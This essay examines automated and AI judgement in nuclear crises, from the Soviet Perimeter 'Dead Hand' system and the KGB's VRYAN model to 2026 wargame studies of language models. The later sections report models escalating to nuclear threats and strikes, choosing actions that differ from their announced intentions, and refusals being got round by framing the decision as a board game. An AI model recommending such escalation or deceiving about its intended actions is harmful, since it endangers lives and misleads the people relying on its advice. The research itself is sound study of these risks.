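Petrov's case most strongly supports the view that individual judgement mattered. He was judging the output of a new system before any radar could confirm it, and he later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and might have acted differently. That is his own opinion and can't be tested, but his case still gives much less reason for confidence than the American ones, in which the contradicting evidence appeared on the same displays as the false alarm.

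The checks were the main reason the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended as they did. But those alarms came when few people expected an attack, and officers who don't expect one more readily believe radar that shows no missiles. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, but there were too few to show how the same checks would perform when commanders already think war is likely.

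## Automatic retaliation: Perimeter and the case for a machine that launches

Automatic retaliation is meant to guarantee a second strike even if an attack has killed everyone with the authority to order one. Once leaders had enabled the machine in a crisis, it could act on signs of attack without another decision from them. This would remove the human check that ended the false alarms of the Cold War, when people dismissed what a computer had reported.

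Other arrangements serve the same aim but leave the decision to a person. Under advance delegation, a leader authorises officers to launch if an attack cuts them off from the government. Dwight Eisenhower gave American commanders this authority in signed letters. According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), John F. Kennedy's advisers thought the letters could easily lead to an unauthorised launch, but Kennedy neither revoked them nor signed new ones. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, believed he could order a launch if communications with Kennedy failed. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that versions of this arrangement lasted until at least the mid-1980s.

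A British prime minister's sealed letters also settle the matter beforehand, but a submarine commander has to open the letter and act on it.

Communication rockets only pass on an order that someone has already given. The United States kept six in Missouri, each carrying a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. After receiving a launch order, the crew would record themselves reading it aloud, store the recording in the rocket, and fire the rocket to broadcast it.

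### How Perimeter works

Soviet leaders would not delegate launch authority, which Blair attributes to a political culture of control from the top. They dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand". Blair pieced together its workings from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter from a reference book on Russia's arsenal, covers much of the same ground. Together they give this sequence:

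1. The leadership enables the system. In the chapter's account, the supreme commander authorises retaliation in advance, probably while putting the forces on full alert. In Blair's, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow, with part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Equipment checks whether it has lost contact with the leadership.
3. Detectors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, using seismic shocks and other effects.
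4. If contact has gone and the detectors have registered explosions, a small duty crew carries out its part of the procedure.
5. A buried antenna sends the launch order to command rockets up to 600 miles away. They take off and broadcast the order and the unlock codes over the missile fields for between 20 and 50 minutes.
6. Missiles in silos launch without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too.

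On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, one missile was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula.

### Does the crew decide?

Blair and two other writers on Perimeter, Valery Yarynich and David Hoffman, disagree mainly about the fourth step. Blair writes that the crew carries out only "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is automated. Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, saw the people in the bunker as the system's safety catch, and replied to Blair in a 1994 newspaper article called "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch".

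Hoffman, a journalist, also put the decision in the crew's hands in his 2009 history *The Dead Hand*, and a description in Daily Kos (2009) agrees. Three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow with a checklist of three questions: whether the system was switched on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers were yes, they had the power to launch.

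Most of what outsiders know about the crew comes from a handful of people. Yarynich was one of Hoffman's main sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Yarynich also spoke at length to Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired*. The reference chapter cites both Blair and Yarynich.

Former Soviet officials interviewed by Hines and colleagues contradicted each other about whether the Soviet Union ever built a version with no crew.

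| Official | Account of the fully automatic trigger |
|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | It exists, needs nobody to press a button, and is switched on only in a crisis |
| Viktor Surikov, missile designer | His team designed it, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff adviser | The Soviet Union explored the idea and stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable |

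Surikov gave the most detailed account. He said his team designed a trigger that combined seismic, light and radiation sensors, and two senior officials approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin. Yet nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same American researcher that the system was in place.

Surikov had little reason to deny a success of his own, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* supports him. In the original plan, the command station would have launched the rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The chapter concludes that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed this version, partly because officials feared that nobody would be able to stop it. The 1984 test doesn't settle the matter because it showed only that a command rocket could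 relay an order, not that sensors could produce one. The fully automatic version probably never entered service, but the National Security Archive notes that other interviewees backed Korobushin and that Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga later agreed with him.

If the crew does decide whether to launch, Perimeter is closer to a system of advance delegation, with communication rockets to transmit the order, than to a machine that launches by itself. But the crew may have little real choice. The officers are underground and cut off, the conditions for launch on their checklist have all been met, and they have almost no independent information that could justify refusing.

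Little is publicly known about the system's present state. The reference chapter, from around 2000, lists a newer version with command rockets based on the SS-25 missile. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that Perimeter was still in place, on lower alert. The Moscow Times (2020) cited reports that Perimeter would trigger ICBM launches automatically, but repeated press reports are not evidence that Russia has removed the crew.

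### The case for a machine

An attacker might hope to avoid retaliation by killing the few people who can order it. A machine that launches without them removes that hope and much of the reason to attack. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths also have less need to rush a launch on an uncertain warning.

Blair describes declassified American studies that all found a small number of Soviet weapons could destroy the leadership in Washington and its means of sending orders. Missiles from submarines near the coast might have arrived in six minutes, possibly before anyone had told the president. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that knowledgeable Soviet leaders also did not trust their own command system and missiles to survive an attack and respond effectively.

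But even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack if the damage would be great enough. An attacker who destroyed Washington would still have to worry about surviving generals, the president's successors and submarines at sea. The submarines would need an order to launch, so their survival isn't a complete answer to the argument. The British letters provide that order without a machine, but they require trusting a captain with the decision.

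Herman Kahn had already taken the demand for certainty to its limit with his imaginary "doomsday machine", a computer wired to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If the United States came under attack, the machine would set them off automatically and nobody could stop it. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that Kahn invented it to dramatise the flaws he saw in the orthodox view of nuclear war as instant, total and unstoppable. In *On Thermonuclear War*, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine did well on fear and certainty, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and one failure would kill too many people, too automatically.

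Perimeter is less extreme than a doomsday machine, because it has to be enabled first and it fires ordinary missiles at targets that planners have chosen. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, thought the difference was smaller than it appears. In a passage published by WTTW, he argues that smoke from burning cities would make even a fraction of the existing arsenals a doomsday machine, whoever gave the order.

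### A secret deterrent

An automatic retaliation system can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. ABC News reported that when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." If someone in his position was surprised, the system can't have done much to deter an American first strike during the Cold War.

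Thompson offers a better explanation of Perimeter's purpose. In remarks quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), he accepts that the Soviets were secretive and feared that the United States might disable the system, but adds that they also built it "to deter themselves". A Soviet leader who received an ambiguous warning could enable Perimeter and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was real, the country would still retaliate.

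This is the strongest part of the case, and it doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about the system. In the launch-on-warning calculation, the less a leader would lose by waiting, the more certain the leader had to be of an attack before launching. A guaranteed retaliation order reduces the loss from waiting, so it should raise that threshold, but it can't protect the missiles. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian missile general, has said that by the time Perimeter went into action, Russia would have few missiles left to launch.

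There is also little sign that Perimeter made Soviet planners more willing to wait before launching. Blair notes that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning as well, and argues that doubts about every form of retaliation left both sides inclined to strike first in a crisis. No public record shows a Soviet or Russian leader enabling Perimeter in a real crisis and choosing to wait because of it.

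### False activation

RAND treats a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. For Perimeter to launch by mistake, someone must have enabled it, contact with the leaders must fail, and the sensors must register explosions. If a crew makes the final decision, it would also have to agree to launch.

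Requiring several conditions helps most if they fail independently, as with two warning sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system stays enabled through a month of crisis. Faults have a 1 in 100 chance of cutting off the leaders for long enough to count, and the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly registering explosions at the same time. If these failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000.

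A real explosion could satisfy both conditions if a single warhead hit Moscow through an accident, an unauthorised launch or a deliberately limited strike, killing the leaders, cutting the lines and setting off the sensors. If the chance of that during the month is 1 in 1,000, the total risk becomes about a hundred times higher. The sensors would be working perfectly, but they measure light, shaking and radiation, which don't show who fired the weapon or whether more are coming. In Blair's account, the response would be a massive salvo.

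Lost contact is also an uncertain sign that the leaders are dead, because command systems can malfunction on their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that Russia's central command system periodically fell into a neutral mode in which it could not send commands. In a few other incidents, missile silos or regiments reported that they were in "combat mode". Russian officials denied that controls were weakening, and the main system could still prevent an accidental launch.

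An experienced crew might recognise a fault or a single stray warhead and refuse to launch. That possibility makes a mistaken war less likely but also makes retaliation less certain, and a designer can't remove the uncertainty without also removing this safeguard.

### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American nuclear strategists, argued for an American system in a 2019 article for the website *War on the Rocks*, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". They wrote that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order, and suggested a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses settled in advance.

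The danger of such a system depends heavily on when it would act. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, waits for nuclear explosions. A machine meant to launch before incoming missiles land would have to act on warning data, so it could respond to the kinds of false alarms that people have had to catch. Choosing the response in advance doesn't reduce this risk, because the president would make that choice without knowing whether a later warning was real.

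Luke O'Brien replied on the same site that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the general then in charge of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, said that month that he favoured AI across the military but was hesitant about using it in nuclear command and control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that machine-learning software could be harder to understand than Perimeter's fixed rules, and that hackers might try to start a war or disable a country's retaliation. They recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces instead, which would remove much of the need to launch quickly.

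### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that an automated system would launch if Russian sensors detected the intervention. The others read that people would control the weapons as usual. The researchers then asked whether the threat was credible and whether Britain should back down.

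When the threat was automated, members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this made them more cautious.

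The result for the public is fairly reliable, because with about 500 people in each group the standard error of a simple comparison would be about three points. For MPs, with about 50 in each group, the standard error would be up to ten points, so a nine-point difference could easily be chance.

Respondents in the experiment were also told that the automated system existed. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, and would be unlikely to share the source code as proof. It would also have a reason to bluff, since it could gain the advantage without running the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a reasonable chance that the system is real might make an enemy hesitate.

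The study's scenario is also very different from Perimeter. In it, Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons first, against a country able to retaliate, in order to protect a conquest. A human leader has strong reasons not to carry out such a threat, so automation could make it much more credible. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is much easier to believe even without automation. The study is therefore better evidence that automation could help an aggressor than that it would help a defender.

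Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, reached a related conclusion in the journal *Survival* in 2026. According to RTVI's Russian-language summary, he grants that certainty is the main attraction of a dead hand, but argues that human doubt, fear and caution make deterrence more stable. Software handles unfamiliar situations badly, and a nuclear crisis would be one. He relies heavily on Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983 and claims, with more confidence than the evidence supports, that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have launched if Petrov had reported an attack.

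Orlando also argues that no treaty could guarantee that every state keeps machines out of the launch decision, so an attacker can never be sure that retaliation depends on a human who might hesitate. He compares this uncertainty to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader can deter enemies by seeming irrational. If he is right, a state gets some of the deterrent benefit of automatic retaliation without building such a system, which weakens the case for taking that risk.

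### Russian and American needs

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* is a conversation with two former American officials. Pranay Vaddi handled arms control at the National Security Council, and Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia. According to the introduction, they think Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. McGuire wants AI throughout the American warning system, but would leave the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president.

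History and geography partly support this distinction. The Soviet Union concentrated authority in Moscow, refused to delegate it and kept most of its warheads on land. A strike on the capital might have left thousands of usable weapons with nobody able to order their launch. The United States relied more on submarines, and its presidents at times let commanders act without them. Russia has inherited much of this problem. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise expect automation to tempt states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike.

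Russia needs a launch order that can still reach its missiles after Moscow has been destroyed. Command rockets and several protected crews can provide that, and a sensor trigger would add only protection against the crews refusing to launch. Soviet commanders seem to have decided that this extra protection was not worth having, even though they feared an American first strike more than almost anyone.

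## Computer judgement of a crisis: VRYAN and language models

Soviet engineers built Perimeter to respond to nuclear explosions. In the same years, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer program to estimate how tempted the United States might be to attack, which no sensor can measure. The KGB called the program VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". More recently, researchers have given a similar task to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by placing them in simulated crises and recording their assessments of the opponent and the actions they choose.

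### How VRYAN scored the balance

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest public account of VRYAN. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. Censors removed the names of sources and other details from the public version.

KGB specialists developed the VRYAN model in the mid-1970s and had it running by the end of the decade. They told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, that they could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. VRYAN held about 40,000 pieces of data, each with its own weight, on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures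 on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

The program set American power at 100 and calculated Soviet power as a percentage of it. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo the results once a month.

| Soviet score | What the KGB took it to mean |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
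| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One report in the review, with its source blacked out, predicted that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks.

The score measured Soviet strength relative to American strength, but the KGB wanted to know about American intentions. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and they could not test this assumption with any of the 40,000 pieces of data. Because American power always counted as 100, a stagnant Soviet economy could lower the score and make an attack look closer even if nothing had changed in Washington.

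A low score also didn't mean that the Soviet Union could no longer deter an attack. The panel based its view of VRYAN on American simulations that approximated it. It believed the model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime goals, or about 1,500. In McNamara's calculations for Soviet cities, the damage added by each further warhead had tailed off long before that number. A planner who only wanted to deter a nuclear war would therefore consider 1,500 warheads more than enough, even though they fell far short of what was needed to fight one.

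### Collecting evidence for a fear

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told an agency conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made military warning the KGB's top priority. A special institute had until November to tell officers abroad what to look for, and some officers thought the rush produced badly conceived instructions. The KGB's station in the United States set up a large new unit for the work.

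*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (1997), calls this collection effort RYAN. It reports that earlier in 1981 the KGB had used a computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

Officers who have orders to look for signs of an attack will usually find some, because preparations for war resemble ordinary military activity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer checks 100 independent indicators, such as whether the lights are on late at a defence ministry. In peacetime about 10 would look suspicious by chance, and before an attack about 15 would. The officer finds 10. Each suspicious sign is 1.5 times as likely before an attack as in peacetime, and each normal one is 0.944 times as likely. The odds of an attack should therefore change by these factors:

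All 100 signs: 1.5¹⁰ × 0.944⁹⁰ ≈ 0.34

Only the 10 suspicious signs: 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

If the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, the full set of observations lowers it to about 1 in 3,000. A report that includes only the suspicious signs appears to raise it to about 1 in 18. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, later recalled that officers there sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe the reports themselves.

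Some of the alarming evidence may have come from the US government. American agencies ran double agents who pretended to spy for the Soviet bloc. The panel quotes the FBI as noting that the agencies sometimes gave these agents military material that could imply an intention to strike first.

In November 1983, less than two months after Stanislav Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and Soviet commanders put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders thought an attack might come under cover of a routine exercise, and much about this one would have supported that fear.

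American analysts made a similar mistake in the other direction. In two 1984 intelligence estimates they dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda, and the panel thought they had explained away the facts that didn't fit. The panel recommended giving each plausible explanation a rough probability and weighing the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst who saw only a 20 per cent chance that the fear was genuine might still have advised caution, since provoking a frightened enemy could do far more harm than humouring one that was bluffing. VRYAN's single score didn't allow this kind of comparison.

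### Did the score influence anyone?

The panel could not tell how far VRYAN shaped the Politburo's thinking. It found no sign that Soviet planners had tied the program to operational plans, or that the Politburo had planned to act on its results. The panel suspected that leaders with engineering degrees would have trusted a numerical model, which is plausible but only a guess. Many senior KGB specialists on the United States had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views, although they agreed that a much stronger America might attack.

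Sources also disagree about how frightened the leaders were. The CIA study judged that genuine fear was closer to the truth than disinformation. Documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some leaders may have been "rattling their pots and pans" to gain advantages, such as stopping the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe. The historian Simon Miles argued in a 2020 article, "The War Scare That Wasn't", that Able Archer did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war.

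Reasonable evidence suggests that some Soviet leaders were afraid, but there is little evidence that a computer caused their fear. The collapse of détente and the new American missiles gave them other reasons to be afraid. The panel also dated the return of calm to the autumn of 1984, but VRYAN put Soviet strength that year at 45, far below its supposedly safe level. If the Politburo had been following that number, it should still have been alarmed. VRYAN more probably made its users' existing fear look scientific.

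### Language models in charge of a crisis

A language model can produce more than a score, including an assessment of what the enemy wants, a prediction of its next move and a recommended reply. Researchers were testing models in this role by 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had several of them run fictional countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and were affected by changes to the scenario.

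Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play multi-turn games against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time.

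The models chose from 30 actions that Payne described in words. Each also had a numerical value, which the models could not see.

| Actions | Hidden value |
|---|---|
| Eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender | −5 to −95 |
| Return to pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war | 3 to 100 |
| Four nuclear warnings, demonstrations and threats | 125 to 350 |
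| Three kinds of limited nuclear strike | 450 to 725 |
| Two threats of an all-out nuclear attack | 850 and 950 |
| Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 1,000 |

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, and the figure appeared in headlines. But the actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a game could be counted without anyone choosing a nuclear strike.

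The three models played very differently.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Actions that matched its announced intention | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
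| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its stronger actions went further than its announcements. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was hard to predict at every level. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every such game against the other models. With a deadline, it always reached 450 or higher and usually won.

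Payne suggests that OpenAI's training had taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that gave way when defeat was near. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in their stories, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. One of them stated as fact that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, as the KGB had feared in 1981. It added that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required nuclear action.

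In one game with this scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. It reasoned that GPT-5.2's repeated warnings were cover for final preparations, much as some Soviet officials may have interpreted Able Archer. In another game, Claude, unlike Gemini, began by doubting the scenario's alarming premise. It noticed that the briefing described its intelligence as having "significant gaps" and first chose to return to pre-crisis positions.

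### Accidents and concessions

Payne built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear warning or anything higher, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps further up. The program showed the opponent only the resulting action. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it in two others, where it chose a limited nuclear campaign and a final warning respectively, and the accident rule escalated each choice to all-out war. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* uses this two-to-one ratio to question how Payne designed and interpreted the accident rule.

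The objection is fair, because three cases are too few to support any ratio and Payne chose the accident rate. At 10 per cent per move, a model that makes ten nuclear-level moves has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. The rule could also only make actions more severe, although a real failure can prevent an order from arriving.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

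The scoring helps to explain this. The side that took the stronger action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down each side's forces, but the score did not penalise civilian deaths, so a concession gave away ground without saving anyone. All-out nuclear war ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A model that did not concede was often following these incentives, and the result doesn't show that it would do the same if civilian deaths also counted.

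### Asking the same question again

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models much simpler questions, and asked them many more times. They used 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 about escalation, a model advised a real nuclear state and had five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers.

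Recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, threats and recommendations of use ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers often varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Staff who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and could not tell that a second run might reverse it. A more consistent model was not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the most consistent and the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

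The answers depended more on which country the model was advising than on the wording. Across all the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected real differences in doctrine or stereotypes in the training data. If a model's forecasts showed the same pattern, they could make a North Korean attack seem more likely before any sensor had detected one.

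Jensen and colleagues also added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

The multiple-choice format probably distorted some of the results. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation. On arms control they chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options had not allowed.

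### The same game in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt could change a model's advice. Nine models advised Alpha, an invented nuclear-armed country competing for resources with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds and let the model choose only the tenth and last move, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch a nuclear strike). A launch always won the game, and Beta could not retaliate. Before the last move, Alpha was either losing, level or already winning by a wide margin. Each model played each of these situations 30 times in each of four languages.

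| Model and situation | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% |

The three Claude models were more restrained overall in Japanese, as was Gemini 3.1 Pro when Alpha was winning. But Gemini 3.1 Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese, so switching from English did not always increase restraint. The other five models launched most of the time in every language.

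A further test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Alpha winning, varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. When given an English prompt and told to reason in English, the model launched 93 per cent of the time. Telling it to reason in Japanese instead cut the rate to 37 per cent. A Japanese prompt with English reasoning gave 80 per cent, and Japanese for both gave 7 per cent. The apparently neutral instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, which is as striking as the effect of Japanese.

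Touchent noticed that Claude mentioned morality or human lives more often when it reasoned in Japanese, although the prompt mentioned neither. In English, it launched in one of the 13 runs that contained such words, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. The words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasons and its decision together. Claude had also translated the prompts, which could have changed their tone. But the drop from 93 to 37 per cent occurred with an identical English scenario, so translation can't explain that part of the effect.

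### What a simulated launch shows

A model's choice in a simulation is not evidence that any state uses language models to decide on a nuclear launch. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos". He is concerned about models that advise people.

The experiments produced different results for how readily the same model would recommend a strike. All three of the 2026 studies included GPT-5.2.

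| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Beat another model over as many as 40 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move in a game that a launch always wins | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

The figures count different things, but the gap between them is too large for any single number to describe GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules. Touchent's prompt stated that the model's leaders expected it to win and did not mention deaths, so even a person who would never use a real nuclear weapon might well launch in that game.

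Touchent presented the decision as a board game partly because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to what those models would do if they treated the situation as real. Refusal is also a weak safeguard, because military staff could describe a real crisis as an exercise and get an answer.

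*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers direct evidence that AI players' goals affect whether they escalate. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players could write their own moves and set their own aims, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, that side also had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

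League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they do not claim to have settled the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with the same model, changing only whether it has a set goal and whether it picks moves from a menu. The experiment would cost little money, and until someone runs it, claims that language models are naturally warlike go beyond the evidence.

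Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest a different cause. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. This is plausible, and League and Dawson's explanation could also be true. A model's goal may determine whether it looks for a way to win, while its training may affect which ways it considers. But training texts alone can't explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in the three studies.

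Comparisons between the models and humans are weak or missing. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders faced real deaths. People playing the same game would be a fairer comparison, but none of the three 2026 studies included human players. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with experts, but without nuclear options. Panda and Reddie mention anecdotal evidence that human wargames also overstate the willingness to use nuclear weapons, so people might look aggressive under Payne's rules too.

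The exact launch rates from early 2026 may no longer hold, because the models keep changing. The three studies used three different versions of Claude Sonnet, and the companies behind the models in Payne's tournament have all released newer ones since. In several studies since 2024, models have been sensitive to the wording or details of a scenario, which is a good reason to test any new model for this.

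### Could models help planners?

Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon should use AI to study how a crisis might escalate but leave the decision to people. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, imagines planners asking how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. He writes that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict an enemy's reaction better than people can.

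It is hard to find out whether they can. A standard statistical test would need nearly 200 comparable crises to distinguish reliably between a true risk of 10 per cent and one of 5 per cent, and there have been none. Running the model a thousand times would not help because, as League and Dawson point out, every run shares the model's biases. In their Napoleonic wargames, AI players leading France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The players appeared to be repeating history, and a model asked about Hainan could likewise be repeating familiar arguments from published writing on strategy.

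Precise percentages would therefore be the least trustworthy part of the output, but also the most tempting to use, because they could be entered directly into a retaliation tree. In the earlier example of such a tree, a change of five points reversed the advice.

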